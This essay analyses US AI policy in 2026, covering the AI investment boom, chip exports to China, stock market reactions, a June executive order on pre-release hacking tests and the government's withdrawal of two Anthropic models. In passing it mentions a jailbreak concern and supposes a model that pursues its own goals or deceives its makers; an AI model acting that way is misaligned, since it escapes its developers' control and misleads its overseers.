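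On November 2, the day before the midterms, Bessent boasted that equipment investment had grown at an annual rate of 16.6% so far in 2026. Inside the Suits, a little-known site that checks officials' claims, found the figure correct in *Said equipment investment hit a record, growing 16.6% a year*. Bessent didn't mention AI, but he was campaigning on the AI boom, since 72 cents of every extra dollar invested went to computers and similar equipment, much of which the United States imports.

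Bessent and Sacks don't entirely agree about the risks. Ruberry (2026), in *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*, reported on October 22 that Bessent had dismissed the idea that the boom posed "systemic" risks to the economy. If a reversal would cause a recession, as Sacks says, the boom is a systemic risk in the ordinary sense. Bessent may have meant only that banks would survive a fall in AI shares.

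The consulting firm Capital Economics sides with Bessent. It expects a retreat in AI investment to slow American growth but probably not cause a recession, as long as demand for AI services stays firm. Its reasons are that data center projects take years to finish and technology companies have hired few people, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). The firm thinks equipment suppliers such as Taiwan and South Korea would suffer more. Sacks's warning therefore looks exaggerated, at least if the slowdown is gradual enough for companies to finish the projects they have started.

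### Building data centers and removing rules

The administration's industrial policy, meaning government action to build up a chosen industry, began on January 21, 2025, Trump's first full day back in office. He stood beside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank as they announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion of private money on AI data centers over four years. Trump promised to use emergency powers to help the companies generate electricity, and said he wanted the project in the United States rather than in a competitor such as China. By September 2025 the partners had planned nearly 7 gigawatts of capacity, roughly the output of seven large nuclear reactors, and the first buildings in Abilene, Texas, were running.

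*Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025, lists more than 90 actions for federal agencies and justifies them as part of a race for global dominance in AI. It directs agencies to look for rules that hold AI back and to consider a state's AI regulations before giving that state AI-related funding. The plan is not a law, but Trump turned parts of it into executive orders the day it was published.

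One of those orders speeds up federal permits for data centers that cost at least $500 million or need more than 100 megawatts of new power. It tells agencies to exempt these projects from long environmental reviews where the law allows, and to offer them federal land and financial help. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites for data centers and power plants, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. In October 2025, it asked the federal electricity regulator to speed up connections to the grid.

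But the order does not override county zoning, which local officials and voters have used to stop projects. The administration also had to respond to anger about electricity bills, and in March 2026 it got the largest technology companies to sign a voluntary pledge to pay for the power their data centers need. The pledge suggests that the White House knew by the spring that fast construction could lose it votes.

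Two lesser-known measures may have been worth more to the industry. In April 2025 Trump exempted computers, servers and many chips from his new "reciprocal" tariffs, which spared the imported equipment that fills data centers. That July's tax law let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it.

The Genesis Mission, created by an executive order on November 24, 2025, uses AI for government science. Stocktwits' *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts* reported that its purpose was to speed up federal research. The Energy Department is to connect its supercomputers and research data in one system, where scientists can train models and use them to design experiments. The order compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project and set a deadline of August 2026 for showing that the system could work on at least one scientific problem.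 By the end of 2025, the department had signed up 24 companies and other organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia.

The December 2025 order against state AI laws told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome, and officials to withhold some broadband money from states that kept those laws. Its stated reason was that American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (Fortune, 2026). In January, Sacks told Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, that "1,200 different AI laws in the states" could make America lose the race. State legislators had introduced about that many AI bills, but states had adopted only about 100 measures by mid-2025, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures.

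An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. The Justice Department formed its task force in January 2026, and the White House sent Congress a proposal for a national law in March. By December Congress had not passed one, and several states had gone ahead with new rules. The order has therefore put pressure on the states without giving the industry the single national rule it wanted.

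### The government as an investor

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of Intel, the struggling American chipmaker. Intel was due grants under the CHIPS Act, which Congress passed in 2022 to bring chip factories back to the United States. Trump's officials turned $8.9 billion in grants into shares at $20.47 each. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said taxpayers should get something for their money. Supporters also wanted an American company that could make advanced chips if a war cut off supplies from Taiwan. The government agreed to take no board seat and to vote with the board on most questions.

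The government owns about 433 million Intel shares, which makes its economic incentive more direct because it now loses money when the share price falls. The shares ended 2025 at about $37, giving the government a paper profit of roughly $7 billion. A $10 fall would cost it $4.3 billion on paper. That is tiny in a federal budget of about $7 trillion, but the president has boasted of the profit and wouldn't want to announce a loss.

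The government also gained a financial interest in Nvidia's Chinese business. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to satisfy earlier export controls. It reversed the decision in July, soon after Jensen Huang met Trump. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips to China. Trump said he had first asked Nvidia for 20%.

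In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales to China of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's raw computing power, in return for 25% of the revenue. A rule issued in January 2026 lets officials approve sales case by case. It requires independent testing in the United States and caps a company's shipments to China at half the number of chips it sells to American customers.

The 15% deal had a legal problem, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The 25% share avoids this by taking the form of an import tariff, which the US government collects when chips made in Taiwan enter the United States for testing on their way to China. The Chinese government was not eager to buy either chip, and it discouraged companies from using the H20. In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that it had approval to sell small numbers of H200s but had not yet earned anything from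 them, and did not know whether China would let them in.

### How the race with China serves both sides

Almost everyone in the debate says America should stay ahead of China in AI. In September Trump said if the country didn't win, "we're going to be put in a very bad position". Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* report, says Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg have told him that losing ground to China matters more than any domestic safeguards. On this view, longer safety reviews give China more time to catch up.

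People who want stronger controls argue instead that if China can steal an American model as soon as a company finishes it, building the model faster helps both countries. They say better security at the AI companies and keeping the best chips out of China would protect the American lead. The administration partly agrees. *Winning the Race* calls for stricter enforcement of chip controls and suggests checking where exported chips end up. *Bessent highlights Trump economy, warns China has 'done a lot of kicking'* (Revell, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Bessent accused China of "kicking" the United States on rare-earth minerals and the theft of AI technology.

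Amodei has used the race with China to argue for caution. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he wrote that a country with a clear lead could use part of it to learn how its AI systems work. If the United States is a year ahead, as Trump says, it could use six months for safety and still be in front, as long as China didn't speed up or steal the results. Chip controls would lengthen the lead and make the pause less risky. Amodei's position also suits his business, because Anthropic competes with Chinese companies that offer cheap models.

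Selling the H200 chip to China is hard to reconcile with the idea of an AI race. American export controls have made computing power one of China's main shortages in AI, and the H200 would help relieve it. Amodei compared selling it to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The 25% fee on the sales is also hard to explain, because it doesn't reduce any risk the chip poses to national security.

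Sacks and Huang defend selling chips to China by arguing that Chinese companies that can't buy American chips will buy from Huawei, which will use the money to improve its own chips. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the administration aimed to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology while keeping the best chips at home. China's reluctance to buy somewhat supports this argument, since its government would probably have welcomed the chips if it expected them mainly to help China. But it could also have refused the weaker chips to get better ones.

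Whether selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China helps the United States depends on how soon Huawei can make good chips in large numbers. If Huawei can soon meet China's demand, refusing to sell costs Nvidia money and gains the United States little. If that will take many years, each H200 sold adds to what China can do in the meantime. Trump's officials could sincerely believe that Huawei will meet that demand soon, but they have not explained why, in that case, the United States should limit the sales or charge for permission.

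### The dispute over a federal backstop

A backstop is a promise that the government will pay if a borrower can't. Suppose an AI company borrows $10 billion to build a data center, and lenders estimate a 5% chance each year of a default that would cost them 60% of the money. They will want an extra 3% in interest, or $300 million a year, to cover the risk. If the government guarantees the loan, the company saves that $300 million a year and taxpayers take on an expected loss of the same size, although the government pays nothing until a default happens.

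OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, made her short-lived suggestion of a backstop at a *Wall Street Journal* conference on November 5, 2025. She said a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to finance AI chips, which lenders are wary of because nobody knows how long they will stay useful. Sacks ruled out a bailout the next day, saying the country had at least five major developers and others would replace any that failed.

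Altman rejected government guarantees for OpenAI's data centers and said taxpayers should not rescue companies that made bad decisions. But he said the company had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories, which he considered a different matter. In October, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers and servers. A tax credit makes taxpayers share the cost of construction, though it doesn't protect lenders against default.

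The argument started again less than three weeks later, when Sacks warned about recession. Some readers thought he was preparing the public for a bailout. He said he was "puzzled" by this, had already opposed a bailout, and did not believe anyone needed one.

Sacks's two statements are compatible, because the first was about one company failing and the second about the entire industry cutting back. But they leave open what the government would do if several companies failed at once, which is when a bailout would be most tempting. Investors who think officials will do anything to avoid a recession may expect a rescue whatever Sacks says, and so may lend at lower interest rates.

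The government already supports some of the industry's suppliers. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to Constellation, which is restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to sell electricity to Microsoft. Microsoft's long contract gives Constellation, and therefore the taxpayers who funded the loan, some protection if Microsoft needs less power. Such arrangements are much smaller than a guarantee of AI companies' own debts would be.

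### What happened to shares after the calls for a slowdown

Chip stocks fell on the morning of Monday, September 14, in response to Amodei's call for slower AI development and Altman's endorsement of it. Nvidia fell by more than 3%, and Intel, AMD and Marvell by 5% to 6%, but Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*).

Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, said a slowdown would reduce Nvidia's sales, but Microsoft, Amazon and Google could stop building data centers and collect the profits from the ones they already own. He doubted that a slowdown was coming, since no company had announced a halt to training. Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought Meta and other developers would use any pause by OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up.

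The S&P 500 closed down only about half a percent. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) attributed the fall to the AI executives' warnings, rising oil prices and rising bond yields. Traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that Wednesday. The warnings probably caused most of the difference between chipmakers' share prices and those of their customers, because oil and interest rates don't explain why Nvidia fell while Meta rose. It is less clear that the warnings caused the small fall in the whole market.

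A president worried about share prices therefore had less reason for alarm than the morning's headlines suggested. Investors expected a slowdown to hurt chipmakers and help some of the biggest technology companies, not to be a disaster for AI companies in general. But they may have stayed calm because, like Luria, they didn't believe anyone would slow down, so that day's share prices are weak evidence of what a binding rule would do.

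### The fall that Trump blamed on the midterms

Shares fell much further after the election, though they rose first. The table shows how the main indexes moved on the most important days.

| Day in 2026 | S&P 500 | Nasdaq | Dow |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 14, after the slowdown calls | −0.5% | −0.6% | −0.3% |
| November 4, the day after the midterms | +1.6% | +1.4% | about +3% |
| November 5 | −4.4% | −5.5% | −3.4% |
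| November 25 | −0.3% | −0.6% | +0.3% |

Investors often like a divided government because it makes big policy changes less likely, which helps explain the gains on November 4. The mood changed within a day, and Associated Press' *AI stocks keep falling, as oil prices and bond yields steady* (2026) reported worries that the election could lead to moratoriums on data centers. Ipek Ozkardeskaya of Swissquote said the Democrats' victory might become an obstacle to "an investment story already facing questions" about spending, returns and financing. South Korea's main index, which depends heavily on memory-chip makers, fell 5.3%.

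The worry about moratoriums had a basis. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026), the incoming Democratic governor of Texas had campaigned on pausing data center approvals, and Ohio's had backed a conditional moratorium. However, no new restriction took effect that day, and investors had questioned AI share prices before the vote. The main index of chipmakers fell more than 11% on November 5, then recovered about half of that by the next morning. *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns* (Compton, 2026) also linked the selling to the Democrats' victory.

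That evening Trump blamed the Democrats for the stock market's fall and warned Americans about their retirement savings (Sinkewicz, 2026). On November 22 he wrote that the market had lost more than $6 trillion since the election, that the Nasdaq was down 20%, and that this was "100%" because of the Democrats' "Anti Growth" policies (Trump, 2026). The $6 trillion figure is plausible, since the S&P 500 had fallen by about 9%, but the Nasdaq had fallen by only about 11%.

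Only about a third of the S&P 500's fall up to that point had happened by the end of November 5. The rest came over the following two weeks, when investors had other worries. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026) attributed that day's losses to fears that the AI boom might be over. AI shares had also been falling before the election. The Nasdaq lost 2.6% on October 22 (ABC News, *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026*, 2026), the day Ruberry reported Bessent's dismissal of the bubble.

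On the day of Trump's post, his Treasury secretary, Bessent, warned of another risk, that the Federal Reserve could hurt the economy by tightening monetary policy too much, as Al Bayan reported in *بيسنت يحذر من مخاطر التشديد المفرط للسياسة النقدية على الاقتصاد الأمريكي* (2026).

On November 25, the S&P 500 was down by as much as 3.2% during the day, and Trump repeated the charge in a post quoted in *Trump’s slips bizarre claim in 'told you so' Truth Social meltdown* (Yemi, 2026): "Stocks are down sharply because of the November Third Election results." The index recovered nearly all of the loss by the close, which the unchanged election results do not explain.

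Reporters named several more recent causes of the sell-off. Betz (2026), in *Stocks tumble as AI sell-off deepens, Fed's preferred inflation gauge rises*, pointed to inflation data and the administration's new tariff proposals. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026) added that AI shares were losing some of Monday's gains, which had followed Huang's surprise reinstatement as Nvidia's chief executive. The midterms probably hurt AI shares on November 5, but they are a poor explanation for a few hours of losses three weeks later.

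Trump's posts still show how the incentive works. When shares fall, he can blame anyone who wants to restrict data centers or AI, and millions of people with retirement accounts have a reason to listen. Democrats who take office in January will have to consider this before voting for a strict rule, even if they think he is wrong about why shares fell.

### Is growth the real reason?

According to Raw Story's summary of the *New York Times* report, insiders said privately that Trump feared any pause in AI growth could send the wider economy tumbling. This is the best direct evidence that concern about economic growth drives the policy, but it comes from anonymous sources. Sacks's public statements support the same conclusion.

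The AI boom may have made the administration keep its position on AI, but it can't be why the administration first took that position, which predates any claim that AI supplied half of American growth. The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and Trump did so on his first day back in office. The next month, Vice President Vance told a conference in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

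Belief in free markets could explain only part of the administration's AI policy. It fits the early hostility to regulation, the order against state laws and the faster permits, but not the purchase of a tenth of Intel or the government's share of Nvidia's sales to China, which both give the government a financial stake in the industry.

Donors may also influence policy. Brockman gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC, and Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft helped pay for the new White House ballroom. The administration's positions on state laws and construction match what most of these companies want. Huang's influence seems to come more from access than from campaign money, since both decisions to let Nvidia sell better chips to China came within days of his meetings with Trump. But Nvidia would not have agreed to hand over 15% or 25% of the revenue from those sales if it could simply buy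 policy.

Sincere fear of China explains the Intel stake better than the other motives do, and it gives the Genesis Mission an obvious purpose. The chip sales are the main evidence against it, unless officials believe that selling chips will hold Huawei back. Growth politics explains those sales a little better, because they help Nvidia, one of the most valuable listed companies. The fee would hardly matter to the government, since even $10 billion of sales would bring in only $2.5 billion.

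Growth politics also explains the tariff exemption for servers, which protected the AI boom from Trump's own trade policy, but not why he kept so many other tariffs or proposed new ones while shares were falling in November. He is willing to upset the market for causes he cares about, and AI safety has not been one of them. Most likely, Trump and his advisers came to office disliking AI regulation, friends in the industry encouraged them, and the boom then made it politically harder to change course. If AI investment stopped growing for a few years, restrictions would do less political damage, and it would be easier to see how much of the resistance had been about the economy.

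## Does the Trump administration act as if AI risk were a hoax?

President Trump calls the danger of AI destroying humanity a hoax, but in 2026 his administration treated some AI models as too dangerous to release freely. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two of them, got OpenAI to delay the wide release of another, and set up a secret process for examining new models before release. These measures deal mostly with hacking, so a government could adopt all of them and still dismiss the extinction warnings.

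### What Trump and Vance said before 2026

As a candidate, Trump sounded worried about AI. In February 2024 he told Fox Business that it was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there", and in June he agreed with the podcaster Logan Paul that it was alarming. But he was mainly alarmed by a fake of himself endorsing a product. He mentioned only in passing that some people say AI will take over the human race, and he also called AI a superpower that America should be early to have. His "hoax" posts of September 2026 were less of a reversal than they seem, since he had never said he expected AI to wipe out humanity.

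In office Trump put speed first. He revoked a Biden order that, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), had asked developers to run safety evaluations and to report on models with possible military uses. Vice President Vance made his remark about "hand-wringing" in Paris a few weeks later. Vance was less dismissive in May 2025, when the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause AI if it was getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

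In its first year, the Trump administration's public position was that America should build AI fast and monitor the dangers, not that the dangers were a hoax. Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that AI could be one of the great things ever but could also be dangerous. His AI Action Plan had already called for testing frontier models for national-security risks and for research on how to control AI systems.

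### The alarm over Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company kept it from the public. Axios called it the first model to "trigger panic" in Washington and reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched its abilities by early May. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to banks, and that Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, listened to him.

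Some officials said publicly that the government might need to act. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that Kevin Hassett, who runs the White House National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Musk's xAI. Meanwhile, the White House cyber office was discussing an executive order with the big developers and asked their representatives to sign nondisclosure agreements.

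Trump was due to sign that order on May 21 but called it off shortly before the ceremony. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) summarizes a *Politico* report in which two anonymous senior officials said that David Sacks had phoned the president and stopped the signing. Sacks didn't comment. Trump said publicly that the order might get in the way of American AI, according to AlterNet's *Trump admin delay pulls back the curtain*. Sacks had the same objection, so the two accounts are compatible.

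By May 24 officials had another draft of the order, which is listed in an index of records that the government later refused to release. Trump signed a version on June 2.

### What the June order covers

The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to complete two main tasks. The first was to develop classified tests of how good a model is at hacking, so that the director of the National Security Agency could decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The second was to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", the outside organizations that get it early.

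The order delays release because the same model can help attackers and defenders. If it can find a hole in a hospital's software, the hospital needs to fix the hole before criminals get the model. A month's head start helps with that, but it helps much less against a model that pursues its own goals, because such a model could cause trouble on its developer's computers before any planned release. The order mentions neither loss of control nor biological weapons.

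The rejected May draft would have allowed up to 90 days of access, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Commentators disagreed about who had won. On the forum LessWrong, *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* called the order a fairly major win for the administration's "safety contingent" and a significant loss for Sacks's wing. CSIS, a Washington think tank, thought it showed that people who wanted AI to move fast were still in charge. An analysis in Lawfare, a legal site, found the section on frontier models "conspicuously hands-off".

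That section ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license for releasing AI models. Ten days later, the government took two models off the market.

### How the government withdrew two models

Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos but meant for general use, on June 9. On Friday evening, June 12, the Commerce Department ordered the company, in a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees.

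American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even within the United States. An AI company can't easily check the citizenship of every user, so Anthropic said it had to "abruptly disable" both models for all its customers. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government knew this would happen and meant to block Fable for everyone.

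The stated reason was national security. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the government and Anthropic disagreed about a possible jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that adversaries might have exploited. An anonymous official told Axios that the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said Fable had to stay locked down until the government's own security systems were stronger, perhaps for a few weeks. The models returned on July 1, after 19 days.

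On June 26 OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Altman said the government had asked for this and called it "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it didn't think such a process should become "the long-term default", and warns that these limits could help Chinese competitors. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

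### Why some experts call this licensing

Conner (2026), who works on technology policy at the liberal Center for American Progress, argues in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that the administration has created a "de facto" licensing system for frontier models. In his view, the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who may use it early, and when the public can have it. No single step created this power, but after the government removed Anthropic's models, other companies knew what might happen if they refused a "request." *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, sets out Conner's argument more fully.

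A rough calculation shows why a company might wait for government approval even if no law requires it. Suppose a new model would earn $20 million a day. Waiting 12 days for approval, as OpenAI did between June 26 and July 8, would cost $240 million. If the company released the model anyway and the government shut it down for 19 days, it would lose $380 million in sales and perhaps another $400 million from customers who left for good. The company should wait if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above about 31%. Before June 12, most companies would probably have put the chance much lower.

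The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, also made this argument in *What Should Be Done* (2026), which described the June order as an involuntary approval system in disguise. Another Lawfare article pointed out that "voluntary" means less when the government is also a company's customer.

Conner's description of the withdrawal of Anthropic's models as a stark contradiction of the June order is too strong legally. The order's disclaimer covers only its own section on frontier models and doesn't stop Commerce from using the export laws. Just Security had predicted that courts would quickly block a permit system with no basis in statute. But Commerce used an existing statute, and Congress has exempted most export decisions from the usual court review.

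The system also lacks much of what makes a normal license tolerable. A building permit applicant can read the building code and appeal a refusal, but AI companies have no published standard to meet. The administration said it had finished the framework by its August 1 deadline, but it would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

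On October 30 the government replied that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that these include a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and internal deliberations. Classifying a hacking test makes sense because attackers could learn from it. The deliberations exemption is harder to justify for a finished framework, because it usually doesn't protect a policy once the government has adopted it. Protect Democracy had also asked for the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the program, but received neither.

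Conner worries that a president could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. He offers no evidence that anything like this happened in 2026, though nobody outside the program could have checked.

### Who wanted what inside the White House

In September 2026, several news organizations described a divided administration. On September 2, Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reported tensions between the Commerce Department and the White House's technology office. Two weeks later, Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported that senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails. That same week, the president posted that AI needed no guardrail but himself.

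*The Atlantic* and *The New York Times* also described the divisions that week, and Raw Story summarized both. The table compares *The Atlantic*'s account with one from *Politico* in May and two from Axios in June and October. Most of the table relies on anonymous sources, but Lutnick's signature and Hegseth's break with Anthropic are on record.

| Official | May and June | September and October |
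|---|---|---|
| Susie Wiles, chief of staff | Wanted voluntary early access for the government | Open to regulation |
| Scott Bessent, Treasury | Wanted voluntary early access for the government | Open to regulation |
| Pete Hegseth, Defense | Wanted tighter limits on models like Mythos | Had cut ties with Anthropic |
| Emil Michael, Defense | Wanted tighter limits on models like Mythos | Wary of new regulation |
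| Howard Lutnick, Commerce | Signed the order against Anthropic's models | Wanted the government to stay out of the way |
| David Sacks, outside adviser | Wanted light rules | Wary of a slowdown and new regulation |

Michael and Lutnick may have been addressing different questions, which would explain why they seem to have changed sides. An official can want to keep one dangerous model away from China and still oppose general rules for the industry. Sorting officials into camps obscures this, and makes Hegseth seem to switch from an ally of the safety movement in May to its enemy in September.

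Named officials denied that there was a serious split. In June the White House spokesperson Liz Huston said the president's team was "working closely together". Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz who now runs the federal personnel office, said there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" on the need to win. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) quotes him discussing a "super intelligence" task force that he co-chairs. Spokespeople have to deny splits, and officials who lose an argument have a reason to leak. The anonymous accounts are more convincing here because Trump canceled an order on the day he was due to sign it, then signed a similar one 12 days later.

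Reporters also disagreed about who was in charge. The *Times* found that nobody was coordinating AI policy, according to Raw Story's summary. But according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, Wiles had been the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months. In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his AI czar and gave the new task force 120 days to recommend a policy.

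Wiles resigned two days after the midterms. *Trump replaces chief of staff Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller* (Pantazi, Caputo and Walker, 2026) attributes her resignation to the Republican losses, for which Trump blamed her, so it probably had little to do with AI. Her departure still removed one of the two senior officials who had most consistently supported oversight.

### The quarrel with Anthropic

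Relations between the administration and Anthropic were bad long before Fable. Sacks had already attacked the company by the time it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic had signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million in July 2025, but it wanted to keep its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon presented the dispute as one about who runs the military. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance, which was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. But he said it would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. The principle is reasonable, since few people would want a missile manufacturer to choose targets. Amodei replied that the Pentagon's threats contradicted each other. It had threatened to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply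 chain, and also to use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide its models without the limits.

In February 2026, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon went ahead with labeling it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI almost immediately reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. If so, the limits alone can't explain why the government treated Anthropic so harshly.

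Yet parts of the government soon wanted to work with Anthropic again. Axios reported that by the end of April the White House was working on guidance that would let agencies get around the Pentagon's label and use the company's new models. Wiles helped reopen communication with the company. In June an anonymous source told Axios that Bessent was more reasonable about Anthropic than Hegseth, who had publicly expressed disdain for it.

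### Was the Fable order a punishment?

If the administration was using safety powers to hurt a company it disliked, we would expect it to have treated Anthropic more harshly than its rivals and to have had weak safety reasons. Transformer wrote that it was "hard to tell" whether the motive was safety or a wish to crush Anthropic. The government had no formal test or agreed threshold, and it acted after the launch, when doing so was most disruptive. Anthropic's models became completely unavailable, while OpenAI could serve selected partners.

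But the complaint about Fable apparently came from Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and would lose money if the government ruined the company. The government then restricted OpenAI too, although OpenAI's president is one of Trump's biggest donors. By October it had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Curi's sources. It also gave Fable back after less than three weeks. OpenAI may have received milder treatment simply because it showed the government its plans and agreed to wait, while Anthropic reportedly refused.

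The grudge explains the Pentagon's behavior better than Commerce's, and it also helps explain who had access to the president. Altman and Musk supported parts of Amodei's slowdown plan in September and stayed in regular contact with Trump, according to Raw Story's summary of the *Times*, while Amodei fell out of favor.

### Do officials privately fear extinction?

Officials who believed that AI might escape human control would want to inspect models during training, before companies used them internally. They would test whether models deceive their makers and would probably try to slow the AI race. The June order allows developers to show the government models still "under development", but only to find out how good they are at hacking. The administration also sped up data center development and approved chip sales to China.

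According to Raw Story's summary of the *Times*, the summer's AI failures made some officials take seriously dangers they used to laugh at. The summary lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and interference with military systems. It does not list extinction, even though the sources were anonymous and could have safely mentioned it.

The planned lower-level talks with China are some evidence that officials take AI's dangers seriously, but governments can discuss shared risks without expecting the end of humanity. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, China's foreign ministry itself dismissed talk of extinction as "fear-mongering", according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*. Later that month, Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", which put him at odds even with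 Xi, according to *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026).

Officials may still privately fear AI. An official who expected China to build a dangerous AI anyway might decide that America should build one first, and would then act much like an official who saw no danger. Vance's answer to Douthat came close to that reasoning. But in September 2026 he publicly voiced suspicion about why AI companies suddenly wanted regulation, and nothing he has done in office suggests that he was hiding alarm.

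### Fear of hacking, and fear of a crash

The simplest explanation is that officials fear hacking and economic damage but not extinction. That would explain why the administration tested models for hacking ability, gave defenders early access, briefly delayed release while the defenders fixed their systems, and then allowed a normal release. It would also explain why the Treasury became so involved, since banks are an obvious target. Even Trump boasted in September that his administration had stopped "AI people" from "doing bad things". He didn't say what he meant, but the withdrawal of Fable would fit.

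This explanation doesn't fit the administration's response to the summer's break-ins well, since someone afraid of hacking should want to prevent such incidents. According to Curi, by early October the White House was relying mainly on the companies to police themselves, with outside audits and reports to their boards. Kupor argued that rigid rules would soon be out of date and that such reports carry serious consequences under securities law. He may be right, but the administration acted against Fable without waiting for a perfect rule.

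The White House also lost several officials who worked on AI security during 2026, and the Biden-era job of adviser on cyber and emerging technology no longer existed. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, came from the Republican National Committee and had little background in the subject, according to Raw Story. By June, he and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were blaming each other. Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved, and Bessent's side thought Cairncross was too slow.

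Officials' two economic fears help explain the inconsistency. Fear of a cyberattack on banks is a reason to hold a model back, while fear of a fall in AI shares is a reason to let companies keep going. Bessent was more worried about a cyberattack in the spring, and Sacks has mostly warned about a fall in shares. When the danger was one new model, the government could delay that model for a few weeks without much effect on the boom. Amodei's proposal in September would have slowed the whole industry, and that was when Trump started calling the danger a hoax.

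## How can we tell whether members of Congress and candidates mean what they say about AI safety?

Nobody can tell yet whether most members of Congress mean what they say about AI safety, because they have said little about it and have hardly ever had to vote on it. A few, such as the Republican senator Josh Hawley, have records that would be hard to explain if they were only following the polls. The best evidence is what politicians do when a position hurts them, but supporting AI safety has visibly hurt few members of Congress so far.

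### Why speeches prove so little

The political scientist David Mayhew argued in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) that much of what members do makes sense if they mainly want to be re-elected. One of their chief activities is position-taking, which means saying in public what voters or donors want to hear. Mayhew noted that members get into trouble for voting on the wrong side of an issue, but hardly ever for voting on the losing side. A senator who demands a ban on dangerous AI can therefore get credit for the demand even if the ban never passes.

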